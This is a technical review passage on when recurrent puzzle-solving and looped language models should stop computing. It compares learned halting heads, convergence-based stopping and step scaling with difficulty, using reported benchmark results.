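The halting score helps most when correct answers are rare. On one PPBench puzzle that TRM had failed, only eight of 100 noisy trajectories found the solution. A vote can easily miss an answer like that, but a good halting head can pick it out.

Voting can also fail when a puzzle has several right answers. In the queens task, the model has to complete a partly filled board so that no queen attacks another. Votes for right answers are split among different solutions, while many unfinished trajectories return the same board with no queens added. That board can win the vote, but its halting score is close to zero.

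On mazes, the trajectories often included a correct answer, but the halting score seldom identified it. With 100 trajectories, choosing the answer by this score gained 0.7 of a possible 11.9 percentage points, and voting gained more.

Where the halting score works, using it to stop early can also avoid most of the extra computation. On PPBench, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* describes running the trajectories one after another and stopping as soon as a halting score exceeded 0.9. This took an average of 76 segments per puzzle instead of 1,600, and accuracy was 94.9% instead of 94.6%. Unlike Ge and colleagues' evaluation, this one replaced each finished trajectory in the batch with a new one, so the system also ran faster, answering 112 puzzles per second instead of 6.4.

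### Retrying only the puzzles with low scores

TRM solves most Sudokus on its first run, so they don't need extra trajectories. Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, therefore ran TRM normally for 16 segments and accepted the answer if its halting score was at least one half. The remaining puzzles got retries of 16 segments each until one reached that score. If none did, the method returned the answer with the highest score from any run.

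Each retry restarted from TRM's initial states, but with random vectors in the answer state y for the cells the model had to fill in. Illouz compared this method with PTRM on the same trained networks, using 1,000 Sudokus and 308 PPBench puzzles. The table gives computation as a multiple of one standard 16-segment run.

| Method | Sudoku: computation | Accuracy | PPBench: computation | Accuracy |
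|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 1 | 85.9% | 1 | 68.8% |
| PTRM, 100 trajectories for every puzzle | 400 | 98.6% | 300 | 80.0% |
| PTRM, only for puzzles with low scores | 8.65 | 98.5% | 42.25 | 82.1% |
| Up to 64 retries with a new answer state | 2.03 | 99.4% | 7.08 | 85.6% |

Comparing the two PTRM rows separates the effect of the halting score from the effect of the new type of retry. Using the score to decide which puzzles get extra trajectories, and when to stop, cut computation by a factor of 46 on Sudoku and left accuracy almost unchanged. On PPBench, it cut computation by a factor of seven and raised accuracy. When PTRM ran on every PPBench puzzle, it failed to solve about ten of the 212 that standard TRM had solved.

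The choice of which state to randomize also mattered. With up to 64 retries, new answer states recovered 96% of the failed Sudokus and 54% of the failed PPBench puzzles. Putting the random vectors in the working memory z instead recovered 85% and 27%. PTRM's noise, which also goes into z, recovered 85% and 33% with the same number of retries.

Illouz offers an explanation based on how often TRM reads each state. The first update of z reads the old z and then overwrites it, so a random z directly affects only one update, while a random y directly affects all six updates of z in the cycle and then the update of y. In a separate test, Illouz replaced one of the two states in failed runs and then continued them. One segment later, replacing y had changed z more than replacing z had.

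Restarting was not clearly better than continuing from the failed run with a new answer state, although restarts can run in parallel. Continuing without randomness, far beyond the usual 16 segments, solved 74% of the failed Sudokus but only 16% of the failed PPBench puzzles.

Illouz chose the type of retry partly from results on these same puzzles, so the gains on new ones may be somewhat smaller. On 49 other PPBench puzzles, the new method still beat PTRM by 6.8 points with up to 64 retries, but the size of that lead is very uncertain with so few puzzles. Illouz also tested only one trained network on each benchmark.

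### How well calibrated is the halting head?

A halting head is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with scores near 0.9 are right. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar scores, between a group's mean score and the share of its answers that are right. Choosing among trajectories depends instead on how well the scores rank answers. Ranking can be measured by the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

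Corbett and colleagues measured both on noisy trajectories after 16 segments.

| Puzzles | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| PPBench (42 puzzles) | 0.033 | 0.99 |
| Maze-Hard | 0.139 | 0.68 |
| Mazes that TRM fails without noise | 0.875 | 0.55 |

The head was overconfident on mazes, with an average score of 0.995 when 85.6% of the answers were right. Its ranking also got worse as the model ran longer, from 0.89 after one segment to 0.68 after 16. On the mazes that TRM had failed, the score was little better than guessing.

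The Sudoku figures are inconsistent. Corbett and colleagues also report an average score of 0.961, with 84.4% of the answers right. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between those two numbers, 0.117, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

Illouz's results support the claim that the halting head works very well on Sudoku. It gave a low score to 140 of TRM's 141 wrong answers and to none of the 859 right ones. On PPBench, it also gave no right answer a low score, but it accepted 12 of 96 wrong ones. It missed four of the 12 failures on Nurikabe puzzles and none of the four on Light Up, so the same trained head can be reliable on one type of puzzle and much less so on another.

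The halting head becomes accurate before the network can solve most puzzles. In Dillon's training run, the correlation between the halting signal and whether the model had converged reached 0.97 when the model solved only 19% of the puzzles. Wrong answers also usually kept low halting scores, even when they were nearly right. A typical wrong Sudoku had 78 to 80 of its 81 cells correct, with a few related errors in one row or box, yet fewer than 5% of the failures halted before the eighth step.

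Mazes may be harder to judge partly because the answer key lists only one shortest route, so training teaches the head to give equally short alternatives a low score. When *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* counted any shortest route as right, the gap between choosing by score and choosing perfectly shrank from 11.2 to 6.7 points, so the answer key explains about 40% of the gap.

Corbett and colleagues trained without transformed copies of the mazes, so the faulty routes that Glass and colleagues found in such copies can't explain their result. Corbett and colleagues suspect that the head has trouble distinguishing a shortest route from one only slightly longer. Another possible cause is that a network can memorize 1,000 mazes fairly easily, which leaves few wrong answers for training the head.

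### What happens when the score is wrong?

Corbett and colleagues tested early stopping with the same 16 noisy trajectories. They checked the scores after every segment and stopped when the highest reached 0.95.

| Puzzles | Share of the full computation | Accuracy when stopping early | Accuracy after all 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 14.5% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| PPBench (42 puzzles) | 28.8% | 71.9% | 75.7% |
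| Maze-Hard | 6.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% |

The loss of about two points on mazes is small for such a large reduction in computation, but the head contributed little to this result. The model stopped at the first check, after one segment, on nearly every maze, so a fixed limit of one segment would have done about as well. On PPBench, raising the threshold to 0.99 brought accuracy back to 75.2% and used 35% of the full computation. On mazes, the same change recovered only half a point, because most wrong answers also scored above 0.99.

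The more answers even a fairly good head checks, the more likely it is to accept a wrong one. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of accepting at least one over 64 failed retries. In Illouz's PPBench test, at least 15 of the 84 retried puzzles ended on a wrong answer that the head had accepted, compared with fewer than five of 140 on Sudoku.

PTRM had the same problem when it ran trajectories in groups and stopped as soon as any trajectory had a high score. Accuracy on PPBench was 94.9% with one trajectory at a time, 94.2% with groups of 16 and 92.3% with groups of 50. A larger group is more likely to contain a wrong trajectory that gets a high score early on.

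Strong noise can also make a good halting head unreliable. When *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* raised the noise on Sudoku from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy when choosing by halting score fell from 98.5% to 80.0%. The share of puzzles with at least one correct trajectory barely changed, and voting accuracy stayed within four points of its 98.5% peak. The noise presumably produced states unlike any the head was trained on. Someone who increases the noise to find more solutions may therefore need to switch to voting.

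Corbett and colleagues added large random errors to the halting head's logits and tested it on the Sudokus that TRM fails when run without noise. Choosing the trajectory with the highest final score normally solves 88.4% of these puzzles, but with the errors it solved 65.3%. Choosing the trajectory with the highest sum of log scores over the whole run still solved 83.9% with the errors.

The total is more robust because independent errors largely cancel over 48 cycles, but it can't correct a head that keeps making the same mistake. On mazes, choosing by the total solved 85.7%, slightly less than the 86.9% solved when choosing by the final score alone.

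Corbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If all the trajectories for a puzzle have nearly the same score, reweighting them can't make much difference. The share of weight on right answers can change by at most half the standard deviation of the log scores, multiplied by the power used in the weighting. On mazes, the standard deviation was at most 0.04 and the power was 1, so one round of reweighting could shift at most 2% of the weight. The check correctly predicted that guiding would fail there. Guiding solved 85.6% of the mazes, compared with 85.2% for a single noisy trajectory. But a wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee success, because the head could still give wrong answers higher scores.

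## Can a model stop when its state stops changing?

A halting head learns from labeled answers, and on mazes it learned little that was useful. Convergence-based halting needs no head. The model compares its hidden state before and after each step, and stops when the difference is small enough. A common measure is the relative state change,

δₜ = ‖sₜ − sₜ₋₁‖ / ‖sₜ₋₁‖

where s is the hidden state and ‖s‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

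For example, take the one-number update h ← 0.5h + 1, starting from 1, with a threshold of 0.05.

| Step | State | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.033 |

The model stops after step 4, at 1.9375. Further steps would bring the state ever closer to 2, which is a fixed point because the update maps 2 to itself.

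A small change can also mean that the state is moving slowly. The update h ← 0.99h + 0.02 has the same fixed point, but its first step from 1 reaches only 1.01. The relative change is 0.01, so the model stops with the state at about half its final value. If each change is q times the one before, the remaining distance is q/(1 − q) times the last change. This equals the last change when q is 0.5, but is 99 times as large when q is 0.99.

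*Thinking in Latents* (2026) stops when the change has stayed below the threshold for several steps in a row, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Le and colleagues describe a rule that requires two small changes in a row. Such rules keep a model from stopping because of a single small change that happens by chance, but not from stopping while its state is still moving slowly. *Looped Actor* (2026), which applies a looped network to reinforcement learning, compares the output probabilities of successive steps instead of the states. This ignores movement that doesn't affect the output, but the model has to compute an output at every step.

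### Attractors and contraction

A fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move toward it. In the first example, each step halves the distance to 2. The update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together. An update is locally contracting if it does this only for states within some region. If each step instead multiplied the distance to the fixed point by 1.5, every state except the fixed point would move away.

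A nonlinear update can have several attractors. The update h ← 1.5h − 0.5h³ has two, at 1 and −1. From 0.5, the state goes to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 and settles at 1. From −0.5, it settles at −1, and the change at each step is the same size as in the first run. If 1 stands for the right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the size of the changes can't be used to tell which run is right.

Contraction can also fail because the state overshoots. With h ← −1.1h + 4.2, the fixed point is again 2, but a state that starts at 2.1 goes to 1.89 and then to 2.121, moving farther from 2 at each step. Damping can fix this by mixing the new state with the old one. An equal mix keeps the fixed point at 2 but multiplies the state's difference from 2 by −0.05 at each step instead of −1.1, so the state settles almost at once. Damping doesn't help when the state moves steadily away in one direction. An equal mix turns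 a factor of 1.1 into 1.05, and no amount of mixing brings it below 1.

### The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built a puzzle-solving model around this rule. Their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) has 7 million parameters and a single hidden state, without the two levels of HRM and TRM. At each step, it computes a new state f(z) from the old state z and calculates

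r = (largest change in any one number) / (largest number in f(z))

ignoring signs. It stops when r falls below a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the comparisons with TRM.

Movahedi and colleagues show that the state must converge if the update is a contraction. Before each step, the model multiplies the old state by a learned factor α and adds the puzzle back in. If the layers multiply the distance between two states by at most λ, and αλ is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and each change in the state is at most αλ times the previous one. With αλ = 0.9, the change falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

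The trained model doesn't have to meet this condition. A strongly contracting network can compute less, so training can adjust α freely, and on some inputs the state oscillates without settling. FPRM therefore uses damping, which reduces the share of the new state in the mix if r hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The model calculates r before mixing, so damping can't make an unsettled state look settled. But the model also stops when the share of the new state becomes too small, so a run can end without converging.

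FPRM solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% of Maze-Hard, a few points more than the better version of TRM on each. These differences come from the whole design, including a change to the network's normalization that makes deep computation easier to train, so they don't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone.

Another comparison used TRM's learned halting head to stop the model at test time. In one task, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and tracks their combined effect. The models were trained on lists of 32 rearrangements and tested on lists of 128. A TRM with an added convolution layer, which suits this task, scored 91.4% when it ran its full budget but 65.3% when the halting head stopped it. FPRM scored 98.1% with its own halting rule. On a second version of the task, using the halting head lowered TRM's score by only about one point, though in most training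 runs TRM still used its full budget.

A convergence rule still has settings to choose. In FPRM, slower damping lets the model take more steps and raises accuracy, so choosing the damping means trading computation against accuracy. The reported savings are in layers, not running time, because finished puzzles stayed in their batch.

### Running TRM for 512 segments

TRM normally stops after 16 segments whether or not its state has settled. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran trained TRMs for 512 segments, with the same weights and no added noise, on 1,000 Sudokus from an especially hard subset of Sudoku-Extreme. They tested two models with attention, from separate training runs, and one without.

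| | With attention | Without attention | Second model with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within 16 segments | 59.2% | 74.4% | 52.1% |
| Solved within 512 segments | 87.5% | 91.9% | 72.6% |
| Unsolved at 16 but solved later | 283 of 408 | 175 of 256 | 206 of 479 |
| Never lost the solution again | 859 of 875 | 919 of 919 | 719 of 727 |

The percentages count a puzzle as solved if the model gave the right answer at least once. The models rarely lost a right answer after finding it, so this should not overstate accuracy by much. The first model temporarily lost the answers to 16 puzzles but had recovered all of them by segment 512.

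More than two-thirds of the first two models' failures at segment 16 were therefore unfinished runs. Among the puzzles solved late, the median first solution came at segment 62 for the model with attention and segment 43 for the one without. The second model with attention later solved only 43% of the puzzles it had failed, so the benefit of a longer run varies even between models of the same design.

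The size of the state change clearly separated finished runs from unfinished ones. At segment 16, the median relative change in the first model's working memory was 0.025 for puzzles it had already solved and 0.763 for puzzles it would solve later. Once the model solved those later puzzles, its state changed just as little. In runs that never reached a solution, the state kept changing through all 512 segments.

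Krishna and colleagues also aligned the runs at the segment where each first reached its solution. For puzzles solved late, the answer state changed by a median of 0.238 in the segment before the solution and by 0.878 in the segment that produced it. In 99.3% of these runs, the change in the solution segment was the largest so far. The changes then fell by more than a factor of ten. The solution thus tends to arrive in one large jump, and a gradual slowdown beforehand doesn't signal it.

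This makes a settled state a promising stopping signal for TRM, but it doesn't help decide when to abandon a puzzle. At segment 16, the model's state was changing about as much on puzzles it would solve later as on those it would not solve. A rule that waits for the state to settle would keep running on both groups. With a limit of 512 segments, the first model's 125 unsolved puzzles would use 64,000 segments, four times as many as all 1,000 puzzles use in a standard run. The model might also solve some of them after segment 512.

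### Stable along the path, unstable in other directions

Krishna and colleagues found that the update becomes a contraction once the puzzle is solved, but only along the path that the state is following.

They tested this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small push to each number in the state changes every number in the next state. From it, they calculated the factor by which a small push grows in the direction the state is already moving, and the largest such factor in any direction. A factor below 1 means that the push shrinks. The table gives the median factors for the first model with attention, from 50 puzzles in each group.

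| Puzzles | Along the path, segment 16 | Along the path, segment 512 | Largest, segment 16 | Largest, segment 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by segment 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 25.7 | 26.8 |
| Solved later | 2.28 | 0.31 | 392 | 26.9 |
| Never solved | 3.44 | 2.09 | 529 | 317 |

At segment 512, each change in a solved puzzle's state is roughly a quarter to a third the size of the previous one, so the state settles. But a perturbation in the direction that grows fastest would still grow about 27-fold in one segment. The largest growth factor was above 1 at all 750 states examined, and the same was true of the model without attention.

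A state can settle despite such growth if the growth doesn't build on itself. Suppose the distance from the fixed point has two parts, a and b, and each step applies

a ← 0.3a + 27b

b ← 0.1b

If b is 0, a shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each step. A push of 0.01 to b raises a to 0.27, which is 27 times the size of the push. But b is nearly 0 by then, so a falls to 0.108, 0.035, 0.011 and 0.003 over the next four steps.

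The model with attention behaved similarly. On solved puzzles, a tiny push in the worst direction grew 24-fold after one segment but shrank to a tenth of its original size after 16. In the model without attention, the push grew 6.6-fold after one segment and was still 1.9 times its original size after 16, although the uncertainty range included full recovery. On puzzles still unsolved, a tiny push in any tested direction eventually led to an entirely different run.

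The guarantee for FPRM requires contraction in every direction. TRM settles without it, so the lack of such contraction doesn't rule out convergence-based halting. Without it, though, a small state change is evidence only about the current run, not about how the state would respond to noise or other disturbances.

### Settling on a wrong answer

Ren and Liu found that HRM can settle on a wrong answer. They plotted its hidden state over the segments of individual Sudokus and distinguished four patterns:

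- The state reaches the solution within a few segments.
- It stays near a wrong answer for many segments, then jumps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates and never finds the solution.
- It converges to a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

A convergence rule handles the first and third patterns well, provided it has a step limit. In the fourth pattern, it stops on a wrong answer, but more steps wouldn't have helped. In the second, it can lose a correct answer, because it may stop during the pause when the model would have solved the puzzle a few segments later. When Ren and Liu averaged the loss over many puzzles, it fell smoothly from segment to segment, so the average doesn't show these pauses and jumps.

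In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped two competing attractors, one right and one wrong. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the right attractor, but when it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for a long time or forever. The wrong attractor was a grid with few repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. On the straight line from there to the solution, the number of repeats rose slightly and then dropped to zero. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM behaves as if it were minimizing repeats and gets stuck in a local minimum, but they call it premature to say that it performs this optimization.

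HRM often escapes a wrong answer if it starts from a different version of the same puzzle. Ren and Liu relabeled the digits to make nine more versions of each puzzle, ran HRM on them, and took a vote among the runs that the halting head had stopped. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%.

These findings seem to conflict with those for TRM, where the state kept changing in most failed runs. But the models differ, and Krishna and colleagues report medians, so some failed runs could still have settled. Ren and Liu classified their runs by eye from two-dimensional plots and don't report how common each pattern was. Neither study measured how often a threshold on the state change would stop a run on a wrong answer.

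HRM also settles early on mazes without reaching high accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that its maze solutions largely stabilize after the first update, whereas its Sudoku answers improve over all 16 segments. HRM's published accuracy on these mazes is only 74.5%, though some answers marked wrong are probably alternative shortest routes.

The opposite failure, abandoning a correct answer, is mostly a problem on puzzles unlike those in training, such as the nearly complete Sudokus described earlier. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM kept its solution once it had found one. Convergence-based halting does little to prevent this failure, because it stops the model only once the state stops changing, and on the nearly complete puzzles the state was still changing when the answer was correct.

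### Why oscillation delays settling

A state can also keep changing long after the answer is final. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) traces part of this delay in FPRM and HRM to a single slow oscillation. In FPRM, one component of the state flips from side to side at each step, like the overshooting example above. In HRM, it spirals slowly, turning a median of about 4 degrees per step.

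The oscillation also slows the rest of the state. Suppose u is the oscillating component, e is another part of the state, and both should shrink to zero:

u ← −0.98u

e ← 0.5e + 0.1u

Without u, e would halve at every step, but u soon makes it swing back and forth at about 7% of the size of u, and both shrink by only 2% per step. A component that keeps a fraction r of its size at each step needs about ln(1000)/(−ln r) steps to shrink to a thousandth of its original size. That is 66 steps when r is 0.9 and 342 when r is 0.98.

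Park and Rusch tested this near correct solutions. They removed only the oscillating component from the state, once, and let the original network continue. The rest of the state then settled sooner, by about as much as their calculation predicted, and the answer didn't change. Removing this component's effect cut the median settling time from 218 layer applications to 162 in FPRM, and from 768 to 672 in HRM. The oscillation therefore accounts for less than half of the delay.

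Suppressing the oscillation from the start is a risky remedy. When Park and Rusch halved the alternating component in FPRM before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of movement in another direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and halving the alternating component after the answer had stabilized did not lower it. These results suggest that the oscillation helps the model find the answer, although the 95% interval for the 5.9-point drop is wide, from 0.6 to 13.1 points.

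### Ignoring movement that can't affect the answer

Park and Rusch's remedy is a new network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), whose state can change in some ways without affecting the answer. It groups the numbers at each position of the puzzle into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. The network's layers are designed so that rotating all the pairs at one position together, by any angle, changes neither the answer nor the rest of the computation.

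The stopping rule first finds the rotation that best matches the old state to the new one, then measures the remaining difference. Suppose a position holds the pair (3, 4) and the next step rotates it a quarter turn to (−4, 3). The ordinary relative change is 1.41, which is large. After the rule undoes the rotation, the change is zero and the model can stop.

| | FPRM, Sudoku | QRR, Sudoku | FPRM, mazes | QRR, mazes |
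|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that halted before the limit | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Median steps before halting | 122 | 27 | 36 | 42 |
| Wrong answers among halted runs | 8.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The mazes in this test have only one route from start to goal, so no valid route is counted as an error. The limit was 35,000 steps on Sudoku and 3,000 on mazes.

FPRM's Sudoku result is the most direct evidence that a convergence rule can stop on wrong answers. Every run halted, but about one in 11 gave a wrong answer. Some of those wrong runs may have stopped because damping had nearly frozen the state. With QRR, almost all failures on Sudoku were runs that never halted, so a run that did halt was very likely to be correct.

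QRR's advantage on Sudoku comes from more than the new measurement, because its network is also different and carries momentum from one step to the next. Without momentum, QRR's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%, but still only 0.1% of halted runs were wrong. When FPRM's layers replaced QRR's and the momentum stayed, 23% of halted runs were wrong. Reliable halting therefore seems to depend on the layers that respect the rotations. With one shared rotation for the whole puzzle instead of one per position, the model solved 91.3% of the Sudokus but never halted.

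The new layers are slower, but QRR needs fewer of them. Its median time per Sudoku run was 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for FPRM. On mazes, it took slightly more steps than FPRM and was about as reliable, so the improvement may be limited to certain puzzles. Park and Rusch also set a separate threshold for each task, from 0.03 to 0.15, and reported the checkpoint that scored best during training, which may slightly overstate QRR's accuracy.

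### When do a language model's predictions settle?

Language models can settle too, if their training encourages it. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examined a model that starts from random noise, receives the input again at every pass, and was trained with an average of about eight passes. The changes in its state and predictions shrank together. By the paper's criterion, 33% of tokens were still changing at pass 7, 10% at pass 8 and 0.1% at pass 16. A fixed limit of eight passes would therefore be more than most tokens need, but slightly too few for some.

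Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, studied a model with 404 million parameters that always applies one block 24 times. After every pass, they recorded the word piece the model ranked most likely. A token's settle depth is the first pass after which this prediction no longer changes. Across 65,536 tokens, about half had settled by pass 16, 70.1% by pass 22 and 80.9% by pass 23. The other 19.1% settled only at the last pass.

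Gülbahar and colleagues see room for substantial savings from adaptive halting, but settle depth is known only after the final pass. At pass 16, a prediction that will never change again can look the same as one that will change at pass 20, so a real stopping rule would have to wait longer or accept some errors. The measure also compares each prediction with the model's own final prediction, not with the actual next word, so a token that settles early on the wrong word still counts as settled. Every token counts as settled at pass 24 because that pass produces the final prediction.

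Training probably explains the large share of late changes. This model always answered after exactly 24 passes, so training didn't reward an earlier answer or a stable state. Each pass also has its own normalization weights, so the model doesn't apply exactly the same function each time and may have no fixed point. A convergence rule is better suited to a model trained with varying numbers of passes.

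### What a small state change is evidence for

A small state change is fairly good evidence that the next few steps won't change the answer. It is weaker evidence about later steps, because the state may be drifting slowly or pausing before a jump. Whether it also indicates a correct answer depends on whether the model's failed runs settle too. QRR's failed Sudoku runs almost never settled, so a still state nearly always meant a right answer. FPRM's failed runs all halted, so halting didn't help identify wrong answers.

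A model's state can also change a lot while its answer stays right. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), which applies a recurrent update inside a language model, some questions got the right answer at every depth although the state was still changing. On others, the answer was right at one depth and wrong at the next. The size of the change couldn't distinguish these cases, so it couldn't show whether another step would make a right answer wrong, which is what matters for stopping. Stopping at convergence needs no labels for training, but a user who wants to rely on it has to check, on puzzles with known answers, how often the model settles on a wrong one.

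## Do models spend more steps on harder problems, and does that let them solve them?

A stopping rule can save computation on easy problems without helping a model solve anything harder than its training examples. Researchers often hope for both, so that a model trained on small problems would take more steps on larger ones and solve them too. That hope depends on three separate claims:

- Within the range of difficulty covered in training, the model takes more steps on harder problems.
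- The number of steps keeps rising on problems harder than any in training.
- The extra steps produce correct answers to those harder problems.

### Steps and difficulty within the training range

Graves's parity networks and the Universal Transformer both took more steps on harder inputs. Ordinary text is a poor test of this because nobody can measure how much computation a given word needs. Moosa and colleagues therefore used artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty. In one, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression with 3 to 16 operations. In another, it reads a list of dependencies among 3 to 30 items and names everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly.

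The study compared two ways of deciding when to stop. The early version chooses each token's number of steps before the recurrent steps begin, using the output of a single ordinary layer. The step-by-step version uses a halting head and stops processing a token once its total halting probability reaches 0.5. Both are trained with a penalty on the number of steps.

Both versions took more steps on longer expressions and larger sets of items, although the training data had no difficulty labels. They solved 94.3% of the expressions and all of the dependency problems. The step-by-step version generally needed fewer steps, probably because it can detect how far the computation has progressed.

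A regression on the dependency task supports this explanation. Among problems of the same size, the early decisions depended mostly on how many other items relied on the current one, which the input lists directly. The step-by-step decisions also tracked the progress of the search. Each additional level of search depth was associated with about 0.3 more steps when the model decided step by step, and almost none when it decided early.

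Harder problems did not get more steps per token when they were written in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added both kinds of halting to a language model, with a limit of eight steps, and tested it on school mathematics questions, some with one or two extra clauses. The extra clauses made the questions harder. When the model always ran eight steps, its accuracy fell from 46.3% on the basic questions to 23.5% with one extra clause and 5.8% with two. The step-by-step version averaged 4.1, 4.1 and 4.0 steps per token on the same three sets. These averages would miss any extra computation that took the form of a longer answer.

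### Longer curves and larger mazes

All three claims hold for PonderNet on parity, a small example described earlier. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) tested the claims on harder problems. They added Graves's halting rule to recurrent image networks, with one halting decision for the whole image.

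In their PathFinder task, each image contains two long dashed curves, some shorter distracting ones, and two disks. The network has to decide whether the disks lie at the two ends of the same curve. It was trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments and tested on curves of 21 and 24. In the second task, the network marks the route through a maze. It was trained on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 mazes and tested on 19 × 19 and 25 × 25 mazes. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right.

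The table gives accuracy on the harder problems. The LocRNN and ConvGRU networks learn when to halt. hConvGRU has no halting head, and ran either for the number of steps used in training or until its state had nearly stopped changing. Guessing would score 50% on PathFinder and 0% on mazes.

| Test problems | LocRNN, learned halting | ConvGRU, learned halting | hConvGRU, training number of steps | hConvGRU, convergence-based halting |
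|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves of 21 segments | 92.9% | 82.6% | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Curves of 24 segments | 85.8% | 74.1% | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| 19 × 19 mazes | 86.8% | 75.1% | 16.2% | 50.3% |
| 25 × 25 mazes | 50.0% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 21.4% |

The number of steps also rose with difficulty. Networks typically stopped after four to six steps on 9-segment curves, while LocRNN took nine on most 21- and 24-segment curves. On mazes, the number of steps rose strongly with the length of the correct route. This is good evidence for all three claims, although LocRNN still failed to solve half of the largest mazes.

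The results are weaker evidence that learned halting caused the success. The network without a halting head has a different design, and only one of its three training runs on PathFinder worked at all. On 19 × 19 mazes, running that network until its state settled raised accuracy from 16.2% to 50.3%, so extra steps can help without a halting head. The PathFinder networks trained with a limit of 12 steps, so the nine steps used on a harder image were still within that limit.

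### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a stricter test because the same rule works at any length. In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained small looped Transformers with PonderNet's loss and a separate halting decision for each token. The model repeats a single layer and gets no information about digit positions. It reads and writes numbers backwards, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32 + 81 = 14. This order lets it produce the ones digit first and pass any carry to the next digit, as people do on paper.

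| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers with over 99% of sums correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits | 1.3 |
| 20 digits | 34 digits | 1.7 |
| 40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 |

The number of steps the model took before stopping grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and kept growing for answers longer than those in training. To find out why, Ibrahimli and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its state after every step. The correct ones digit became readable first, then the tens digit, and so on. The state for each digit changed most at about the step when that digit became readable, and the digit's halting probability rose soon afterwards. The model therefore seems to work through the sum in the order of the carries and to stop on each digit once it has the answer. They didn't test this by altering the state, so they can't say whether the model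 depends on this pattern.

A model trained without a halting head, which always ran 40 steps, learned sums of up to 20 digits but did far worse than the adaptive models on 21 to 30 digits. This result comes from a single training run. Without PonderNet's loss, the model was also no longer trained to give answers at many different steps, which might matter more than the halting itself.

Kuo and colleagues found that varying how many steps a model takes during training can help even without a halting head. They trained a looped model to add binary numbers using one step per digit, then tested it the same way on sums longer than those in training. It got 14.3% of them right. When they varied the number of steps in training by up to five in either direction, but still used one step per digit in testing, accuracy rose to 29.6%.

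### More steps, wrong answers

A model can take more steps on larger problems and still get them wrong. Moosa and colleagues trained one model on 23 standard algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a phrase in a text, using only some input sizes. The average number of steps rose with size, but accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from training, even those between two sizes the model had learned.

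If a model can sort lists of 10 and 14 numbers but not lists of 12, the failure can't be due to a lack of steps. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate solutions for particular sizes instead of one method for all of them. A model can therefore take more steps on larger inputs without having learned the algorithm.

They also tested the models on arithmetic expressions of up to about 30 operations, after training them on expressions with at most 16. Accuracy fell steeply for both adaptive versions, for a recurrent model with a fixed number of steps, and for an ordinary Transformer. The step-by-step version did best on the longest expressions, but its accuracy was still low. The adaptive models were trained with a limit of 14 steps, which may have been too few for expressions that long.

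### Too few steps for a longer path

In the graph task of *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026), the learned number of steps barely rose on harder problems. The model has to decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following directed links. It trained on questions that required one to five links, or hops, and was tested on up to 12. Its attention lets information cross only one link per step.

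Chen trained a Universal Transformer with Graves's halting rule, which stops each point separately. At the start and end points, the model averaged about 3 steps for one hop and only about 4.5 for 8 to 12 hops. Accuracy was at least 96% at six hops but exactly at chance, 50%, from eight hops onward.

Chen's own recurrent model has no halting head, so the user sets the number of steps. It answered eight-hop questions perfectly with at least eight steps, but dropped to chance with seven. It failed on ten-hop questions regardless of the number of steps. A version twice as wide got 84% of the ten-hop questions right, so both the number of steps and the size of the network can limit how many hops a model can handle.

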